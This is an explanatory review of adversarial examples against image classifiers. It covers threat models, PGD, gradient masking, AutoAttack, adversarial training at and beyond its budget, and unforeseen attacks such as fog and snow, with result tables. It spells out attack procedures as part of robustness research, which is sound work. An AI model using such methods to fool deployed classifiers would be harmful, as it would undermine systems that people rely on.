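# Adversarial weaknesses that remain in robust and human-aligned vision models

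## Adversarial examples, and why human-like vision might make failures predictable

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, usually while people still see the original class. The best-known cases concern image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier may label a photograph of a monkey correctly, then confidently label it as some unrelated object after a change to the pixels too faint for anyone to notice. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2014, and researchers have since developed classifiers that resist it better. Some of these also resemble human vision in that their decisions depend on edges and shapes that people can see, or on the parts of an object that people use to recognise it. Attackers can still make all of them fail, and researchers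 dispute whether the resemblance helps people predict the failures.

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A neural network converts these numbers into one score per class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct label less probability. The calculus used to adjust the weights also gives the input gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change to each pixel value alone. Most attacks use this gradient, and so does much of the evidence that some classifiers are more human-like than others.

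### Threat models and perturbation budgets

Testing a claim of robustness requires knowing which attacks it covers. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model typically specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a defence without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal may be to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make to the image, and in work on image classifiers "threat model" often means just these.

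Ideally the set would contain every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, point out that no one can define that set rigorously, so researchers use simple distances as stand-ins. They write the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation, and require the size of δ to stay within a perturbation budget, ε. Two measures of size are common:

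- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes.

A common L∞ budget for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, is ε = 4/255. Researchers rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so 4/255 is four steps on the original scale. A red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image at once, independently raising some and lowering others.

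An L2 budget limits the total size of the change instead. With an L2 budget of 3, another usual setting for ImageNet, an attacker could change nine values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone, or move every value by about 2. The L2 norm permits concentrated changes that the L∞ norm rules out, which matters for predicting which parts of an image an attack will change. Neither norm tracks human perception closely. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in both norms, though people would still see the same object.

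### Attacks as optimisation

Finding an adversarial example then becomes a search problem. The attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within the budget:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. Trying every δ is impossible, so attackers follow the gradient. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. For an L∞ budget it goes as follows:

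1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project back into the allowed set, by returning any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of its range, and keeping all values between 0 and 1.
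5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and perhaps start again from another random point.

One round is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. With a budget of four and a step of one, a red value of 120 whose gradient is always positive reaches 124 after four rounds and stays there. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is at most ε.

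Mądry and colleagues checked how much the starting point mattered by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that there might be isolated, far more damaging perturbations that gradient methods would not find.

Researchers run such an attack on every image in a test set and report robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed.

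### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

The bound can be very loose. Some models have gradients that don't guide an attack to adversarial examples, even though such examples exist within the budget. This property is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that rescaling a classifier's logits can cause it. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions or adversarial examples. But it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They found this condition in a published model by Atzmon and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. PGD was almost completely ineffective against the model until they divided the logits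 by a constant.

Gradient masking was widespread among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or extremely small or large. Attacks designed around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model specified for that defence. Athalye and colleagues also warn that something is wrong with an evaluation if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if a larger budget does not help the attacker, or if an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image still fails on some images.

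AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's remedy, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct and target logits by another difference between logits, so rescaling the logits does not change it. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

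For all but one of 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than the original papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The table compares two models with masked gradients with two adversarially trained ones. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Croce and Hein. The figures for Swin-L, a large ImageNet network, come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

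| Model | L∞ budget | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Under a PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 40.2 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

Pang and Atzmon's papers used stronger attacks than the one in the fourth column and reported 31.4% and 43.2%, but the true figure for the first model was zero. Anyone who studied that model's failures with the weaker attack would have learned about the attack but almost nothing about the model. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, call AutoAttack the de facto standard. Its developers recommend it only as a minimum test, so its results are also upper bounds on robust accuracy.

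### Three kinds of model

Adversarially trained classifiers are the oldest of the models discussed here. Their developers run PGD against the network throughout training and teach it to label the resulting images correctly, so that it learns to withstand the worst perturbations the attack can find. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this should also bring a model closer to human vision, because it teaches the model to ignore small pixel changes, as people already do. They then attacked such models with much larger perturbations than those used in training. The resulting images often looked to people like members of the wrong class, whereas the same attack on an ordinary model produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original. Reznik and colleagues argue more cautiously that adversarial training removes the weakness only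 for perturbations of natural images within a stated norm.

A second group of models has perceptually aligned gradients. Drawn as a picture, the input gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like static. In these models it picks out edges and object parts, and following it towards the class "dog" makes an image look more like a dog. The property first appeared as a by-product of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it under randomised smoothing, a different defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Ganz and colleagues trained for it directly, using a loss on the gradients and no perturbed images. They judge the alignment by eye, because many different gradients could look equally sensible to a person. More robustness does not necessarily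 improve the alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which differ in how they affect the match between gradients and perception.

The third approach trains models with data about people. In an online game called ClickMe, a player reveals the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object, while a neural network tries to name it. Many players' clicks are combined into a human saliency map, which shows how much each region matters to people. For animals, the maps tend to favour the face. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used such maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures to train models. Their method, the neural harmonizer, pulls a model's gradient map towards the human one. They expected more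 human-like models to resolve problems with predictability, among other things.

### The predictability argument

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) set out to show why ordinary classifiers surprise people. They altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier gave each one a new, wrong label, then trained a fresh classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new classifier did well on normal, correctly labelled test images. The faint perturbations therefore carried patterns that correlate with the classes in the data, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. A model trained only for accuracy will use these features, but people cannot see them, so an attacker can alter them to change the model's answer without anyone noticing a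 difference in the image.

If hidden features cause the surprise, a model without them might fail in ways that people can foresee. Pieces of this reasoning appear in several of the papers above, and together they make an argument:

1. The model decides by the features that people use.
2. Whatever fools the model must therefore change those features.
3. When those features change, people notice the change or are fooled too.
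4. So people can foresee the model's failures.

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) come closest to stating this idea in *Adversarial Alignment*. They propose that an attack that has to be large and change the features people rely on will probably affect people as it affects the model, and so become less effective. Ganz and colleagues add that people can name the features that make them see a dog in a picture, so they can describe in advance what would have to change for them to answer differently. If a model shares those features, the same description should apply to it.

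None of the three training methods fully guarantees the first premise. Adversarial training limits how much small changes to an image can change the output, but Linsley and colleagues note that it doesn't constrain which part of the image a successful attack alters. Training on saliency maps addresses location, but Fel and colleagues warn that two observers may attend to the same region and still use it differently. For example, a model could focus on the monkey's face, as people do, but classify the image by the texture of the fur.

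The second premise needs a stronger first premise than the one given. A model that uses other features as well as human ones can be fooled through the others. Even a model that uses only human features may weigh them so differently from how people do that a change too slight for a person to notice alters its decision, in which case the third premise also fails.

Someone who sees odd smears across the face in a picture can tell that it has been tampered with, but might not have predicted that smears there would defeat the model, or what the model would answer. People may also see a disturbance and dismiss it as harmless noise. Linsley and colleagues raise this possibility for highly accurate models whose attacks are visible but fall outside the features that matter to people. And if a perturbation makes the monkey look convincingly like a dog to everybody, it is doubtful whether the model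 has made a mistake.

### Four things one might predict

"Predictable" can mean at least four things here, and a model may be predictable in one sense but not in another. Each experiment on robust or human-aligned classifiers therefore has to be judged by which of these kinds of predictability, if any, it supports.

One question is whether the model fails on a given image within a given perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is a rate for a whole test set, so it doesn't show which images will fail. Of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Swin-L labels 797 correctly, and AutoAttack at 4/255 makes it mislabel 174 of those. To predict these failures, a person would have to pick out the 174 by looking at the pictures.

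Adversarial failures can also be measured by how large a change they require. Linsley and colleagues run an L2 version of PGD with different size limits, using binary search to approximate the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds. They call the average of these sizes over many images the model's perturbation tolerance. Since a better attack might find smaller changes, this measure is also an upper bound on the true value.

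Linsley and colleagues compute adversarial alignment, the rank correlation between where an attack alters an image and where human saliency maps give weight. They chose L2 attacks partly because an attack that keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel compares poorly with a graded human map. They illustrate the measure with an image of a snow monkey and three networks. A weak perturbation in the wrong places fools the first network. The second withstands more, but the perturbation that finally fools it still misses what people look at. The third is fooled only by a strong perturbation that falls on the face. In principle, a model could have high tolerance but poor alignment, withstanding enormous perturbations almost everywhere and still failing because of one pixel at the border.

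The last thing to predict is the wrong label itself. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses it, but in an untargeted attack it depends on the model and the search, and ImageNet has 999 possible wrong labels. Some are far easier to predict than others. Athalye and colleagues remark that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may mean little, which is why they used random target classes in their own ImageNet attacks. There is some evidence that people can predict the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people chose which label a machine would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. However, choosing from a list of labels is much easier than naming one unprompted. Reznik and colleagues raise a further difficulty for robust models. An image optimised to change such a model's answer may well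 change people's answers too, but a partial match between the model and people would be enough to produce that effect. It does not show that they place the boundary between two classes in the same position, and the label is hardest to predict near that boundary.

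## Adversarially trained classifiers at and beyond their training budget

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier resist attack. Developers choose a perturbation budget, defined by a norm and a maximum size ε, and train the network to give the correct label under every change within it. Attacks within the training budget still fool the best of these models on about a fifth of the images they would otherwise label correctly. At twice that budget, the models researchers have tested fail on most images. People also stop recognising images if the changes are large enough, so a model's failure is surprising only where people can still see the original class.

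### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead lowered the loss on the worst altered version of each image, which puts a maximisation inside a minimisation:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search problem, which developers solve approximately with PGD. Training repeats these steps:

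1. Run PGD on a batch of training images, using the network's current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

Adversarial training has to run a new attack on every batch, because each update to the model changes which perturbations fool it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with a single attack step, then finishing briefly on full-size images with three steps.

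TRADES, a popular variant, uses separate loss terms for accuracy and stability. One is the loss on unaltered images, and the other penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. Developers set the weight of the penalty to balance robustness against clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

With an L∞ budget, the allowed images form a box around each training image. The training objective places no condition on images outside the box, whether the attacker reaches them with a larger perturbation or a different kind of change, such as a rotation. It also does not control which features the network uses.

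Adversarial training does not guarantee the correct label, even for perturbations within the training budget. PGD may miss the worst perturbation because, as Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) note in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, it is prone to stopping at local maxima, where no small step raises the loss further. Training also lowers the average loss, which can leave some images poorly protected. And the network never trained on new images or their perturbations.

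Keeping the original label also assumes that everything in the box still looks to people like the original class, which becomes less likely as ε grows.

### Accuracy within the training budget

RobustBench is a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model for an L∞ budget of 8/255 was a large convolutional network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. No listed model was newer than 2024. A conventionally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy has 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

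The model in second place, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network. This raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack designed to get around operations with unhelpful gradients lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the original network. The apparent gain was probably due to gradient masking.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 74.97%, which is missing from the leaderboard. The model is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For ImageNet at 4/255, Wang, Li and colleagues reported 71.0% on 5,000 test images, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. Their model has a billion parameters and trained on more than a billion web images.

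A more direct measure of the remaining weakness is the share of correctly classified images that an attack can make a model misclassify. The table shows this share, calculated for seven models, each tested at its training budget. The ImageNet figures come from Reznik and colleagues, who tested four models on the same 1,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench and Wu and colleagues.

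| Model | Dataset and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Correctly labelled images that the attack breaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 41 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 60.1 | 24 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7 | 62.3 | 22 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 49 |
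| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 21 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.8 | 75.0 | 22 |

Swin-L withstands the attack on 78% of the images it labels correctly. Anyone who claims to predict its failures on these images must therefore be right more than 78% of the time, because always guessing that the model will withstand the attack is that accurate.

Models trained with different versions of adversarial training often fail on the same images. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with four versions and attacked each resulting model with ten-step PGD. For more than 80% of test images, either all four models withstood the attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of the adversarial examples defeated every model. The models' wrong answers also followed similar patterns, and examples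 that fooled one model usually fooled the others.

A network's outputs also partly indicate which images are vulnerable. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. Images close to a class boundary have small margins, and networks misclassify them far more often under attack. Fakorede and colleagues therefore replace the fixed training budget of 8/255 with exp(α · margin) × 8/255, where α is a constant, so that images with larger margins receive larger perturbations.

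Someone who can run a similar model or read the probabilities could therefore predict many failures. But the predictability argument requires that people can predict failures by looking at the picture, and neither method relies on that.

Adversarial training also causes errors on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of conventional ones. On ImageNet, the robust models averaged 8.5 points below conventional networks of the same architecture and 17.9 points below the best conventional model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gaps were 7.6 and 12.0 points. More than half of the CIFAR-10 models had no exact conventional counterpart, so Bunzel compared those with similar architectures. Using only exact matches gave almost the same gap, 7.9 points instead of 7.6.

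Only two robust models beat their matched counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison may even understate the robust models' disadvantage, because many of them trained on millions of extra images, while the conventional ImageNet figures come from the original training recipes, which developers have since improved.

### What happens at larger budgets

True robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget ε grows. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so if a classifier can be fooled on an image at the smaller budget, it can be fooled at the larger one. Measured accuracy can rise only if the attack searches the larger set less effectively.

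Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, measured the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained models with four existing methods at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and tested each model at both budgets. PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues. AWP adds perturbations of the network's weights to TRADES, and FAT stops the attack early during training. GAMA is a gradient-based attack whose results at 8/255 are within about half a percentage point of AutoAttack's. Square Attack uses no gradients.

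| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA at 8/255 (%) | GAMA at 16/255 (%) | Square Attack at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 15.8 | 26.5 |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 32.3 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.6 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 19.7 | 28.5 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6 | 40.9 | 15.9 | 24.2 |
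| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 15.2 | 25.1 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3 | 47.7 | 22.9 | 29.5 |

The models trained at 8/255 label about half the images correctly under attack at that budget, but fewer than a fifth at 16/255. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports an even steeper drop on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. A model trained at a budget of 0.1 scored 73.0% at that budget and 8.4% at 0.2, below the 10% expected from guessing.

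Training at the larger budget is only a partial remedy. It raised PGD-AT's accuracy at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7% but lowered its clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES and AWP did worse on every measure when trained at 16/255 than when trained at the smaller budget, including accuracy at 16/255.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the problem to the training labels. They show a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. Adversarial training still requires the network to answer "frog", which conflicts with what it learns from ordinary pictures of deer.

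Fast adversarial training saves time by using very few gradient steps, but some versions fail completely at large budgets. *SORA* (2026) compares several. With N-FGSM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD fell from 66% for a model trained and tested at 4/255 to 29% for one trained and tested at 16/255, and clean accuracy fell from 87% to 61%. MultiGrad produced a model at 16/255 with 75% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. This pattern is typical of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not a stronger one.

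Addepalli and colleagues propose to let the network change its answer when people would change theirs. Up to three quarters of the final budget, their method is ordinary adversarial training. After that it alternates between two kinds of training step:

- In one, the attack must keep the image similar to the original according to LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual similarity. The network learns to keep its original answer.
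- In the other, the attack has no such restriction. The network learns to give a mixture of its answer to the original image and its answer to a version perturbed at least as heavily.

On RobustBench, the larger of the two networks has 85.3% clean accuracy and 58.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. However, training uses the network's own answers for the altered images instead of human labels, which assumes that the two already roughly agree.

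An attacker without access to the network's gradients may gain much less from a larger budget. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models and found that robustness did not collapse even at much larger budgets. Only one attack, TREMBA, exceeded a 30% success rate at extremely large budgets. This does not contradict the falls in the table, because black-box attacks may miss adversarial examples that exist. But predicting how often a model will fail in practice requires knowing what the attacker can see, as well as ε.

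### The grey-image limit

At a large enough budget every classifier must fail on nearly everything. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, no value is more than 0.5 away from the midpoint. An L∞ budget of 0.5 therefore lets an attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier can give that square only one label, c, so it fails on every image from any other class:

robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 ≤ share of test images in class c

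This share is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, because both test sets have equal numbers of images in each class. No training method can avoid this limit, which applies to anything that assigns one label to each image, including a person.

A similar argument works at smaller budgets. Suppose two images belong to different classes and their corresponding pixel values differ by at most d. Their average is then within d/2 of both. A classifier can give this average only one label, so at a budget of d/2 it must fail on at least one of the two images.

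Low-contrast images are especially vulnerable. If all the pixel values in a hazy photograph lie between 100 and 132 on the 0–255 scale, an attack with a budget of 16/255 can set them all to 116 and erase the object. Addepalli and colleagues found a relation between an image's contrast and whether an attack within a given budget can change the class that people see.

A budget of 0.5 is about 16 times the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and 32 times the usual budget for ImageNet, so the limit does not explain the failures at 8/255 or 16/255. But it shows that a classifier is certain to fail at some budget. People must still recognise the object for a failure at a large budget to be evidence that the model differs from them.

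### Whether larger models would close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether CIFAR-10 robustness is only a matter of scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted several formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one of these is:

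L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images, while A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the data. As the model and dataset grow, the loss falls towards E but never below it. When the synthetic images are imperfect, both B and E depend on their quality.

The formula led to more efficient training. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time. The study's best model took a little over 10^21 operations.

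The plateau is less certain than the slowness of progress. Predicting it requires extrapolating to about a billion times the compute of the study's best model, using a formula that assumes a minimum loss. For one of the datasets, that minimum is 0.56, but a plain power law without a minimum, also fitted in the study, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations. All the networks in the study belonged to one convolutional family, and Wu and colleagues' transformer has since passed the best of them by more than a point.

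Scale also slowly improves robustness to other attacks among mostly conventional models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks did not use gradients, had no size limit, and included random perturbations, overlaid geometric patterns and changes in artistic style.

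A tenfold increase in training data reduced the attacks' average success rate by 3.2 points, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4. According to the formula for data, going from the smallest training set to the largest lowers the success rate only from about 36% to 23%. Part of that drop may be due to model size, because the models with more training data also tended to be larger.

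Zimmerli and colleagues also showed the geometric patterns to six people, who chose among ten classes. The participants averaged above 93% accuracy at every opacity, while some of the models deteriorated badly from the faintest pattern onwards. The models clearly failed before people did, although most of them had not been trained against such patterns.

### Whether the model fails before people do

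Adversarially trained models compare more closely with people at the standard CIFAR-10 budget. Addepalli and colleagues describe perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible, those of 16/255 as partly changing some images, and those of 32/255 as often changing the class people see. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even perturbations of 8/255 can mislead people when the attack targets a very robust model.

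The researchers took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the original versions.

The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that participants would have correctly labelled the 7,371 attacked images that did not fool the model, which would make their accuracy on the whole attacked test set 90.46%. This implies that they recognised about 64% of the images that fooled the model. GPT-4 recognised 44%.

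An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images (about 280, or 11% of the model's failures), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. In the other invalid images, the attack had left no clear object of the original class.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that invalid images explain the predicted plateau, since the human estimate and the scaling formula are both near 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but the two numbers measure different things. The attack was optimised against the network, so the human figure does not measure people's own robust accuracy, which might be much lower under an attack aimed at them. Some errors are also unrelated to the attack, since the network mislabels about 630 of the 10,000 images without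 any perturbation and the raters mislabelled more than a tenth of the 2,629 originals. Three raters from the research team are also too few to establish a general human limit.

The study does not show whether the model or the people would fail first as the perturbation grows. An attack that maximises the loss tends to use the whole budget, even after the model's answer has changed. An image that confuses people at 8/255 may therefore have already fooled the model at 3/255, when everyone could still see a horse. To find out, researchers would need to identify the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image and show people that version.

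Invalid images account for only a minority of the failures, since people could still recognise 72% of the images that fooled the model. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap remains about 17 points.

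## Adversarially trained classifiers under kinds of attack they were not trained on

Adversarial training protects a model against one specified set of changes. An attacker can go outside that set by using a larger perturbation, using one that is small in a different norm, or bending the image, tinting it or covering it with artificial snow. Classifiers trained with an L∞ or L2 budget resist some of these attacks much better than ordinary classifiers do, but barely resist others. Researchers have tried to prepare models for unforeseen attacks by training them with a distance measure that imitates human perception or by cleaning each image before the model sees it. Perceptual training roughly doubled or tripled accuracy against a mixture of attacks, from a low base. In 2022, image cleaning appeared to work far better against L∞ and L2 attacks, but stronger tests later lowered its measured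 accuracy.

### How little one norm covers of another

On a 224 by 224 pixel image, an L∞ budget of 4/255 lets each of the 150,528 values move by about 0.0157. The L2 norm gives very different sizes to different points on the surface of the resulting box:

- A perturbation that changes one value by 0.0157 has an L2 size of 0.0157.
- A perturbation that changes every value by 0.0157 has an L2 size of √150,528 × 0.0157, or about 6.1.

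The largest L2 ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 0.0157, although the corners of the box are 6.1 from its center. Perfect robustness within the box would therefore guarantee robustness to L2 perturbations only up to that radius, about half a percent of the usual L2 budget of 3.

A perturbation of L2 size 3 fits inside the usual L∞ box of ε = 4/255 only if it spreads over at least 36,577 values, 24% of the image, so one concentrated on an eye or a beak does not fit. An L2 budget of 3 also lets the attacker change a single value from 0 to 1, so a box containing every such perturbation would need ε = 1, which allows every possible image. Robustness within an L2 radius of 3 gives a better guarantee against L∞ attacks, because the L2 ball contains the whole L∞ box up to 3/388, or about 2/255, half the usual L∞ budget.

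A network trained for robustness in one norm may be more robust in another than geometry guarantees. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured this on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, using attack budgets that people found about equally noticeable. A model trained against L∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under them but only 3.7% under L2 attacks. A model trained against L2 attacks kept 41.0% under those and 46.1% under L∞ attacks. The mismatch between the norms is smaller on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values, and an L∞-trained model there kept 19.2% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.

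### Attacks that no pixel norm describes well

Other attacks optimise the settings of an image effect instead of the pixel values themselves. The attacker writes the altered image as A(x, δ), where A is the effect and δ its settings, and runs PGD on δ within a budget. The main families are:

- **Spatial warping** moves pixels by small distances, so that the object bends as if printed on rubber.
- **Recolouring** applies one rule to the colours of the whole image, turning each into a similar colour.
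- **JPEG attacks** alter the frequencies that the JPEG format stores for each small patch, then decode the picture.
- **Fog** covers the picture with simulated haze, whose pattern the attacker optimises.
- **Snow** adds flakes at random places and optimises their brightness and direction.
- **Gabor noise** overlays patches of wavy stripes.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the fog, snow, JPEG and Gabor attacks. Fog or snow with random settings had little effect on a classifier, while the optimised versions caused confident errors. The optimised snowflakes were also fainter than the random ones, so how much of the object the snow hides is a poor guide to its effect on the classifier.

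Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks at a single strength, and tested them with 200-step targeted attacks. For each attack, they summed a model's accuracy at six strengths and expressed it as a percentage of the total that adversarial training against that attack can reach. A model that scores 100 therefore does as well as one trained for that attack. The last column averages the scores for warping, JPEG, fog, snow, Gabor noise and an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all pixel changes.

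| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L∞ | Score against L2 | Mean score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks outside the norm used in training. But raising the L∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the L∞ score by 16 points while lowering the score against unseen attacks by more than 10. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have preferred the model that did worse against unseen attacks. Training against L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

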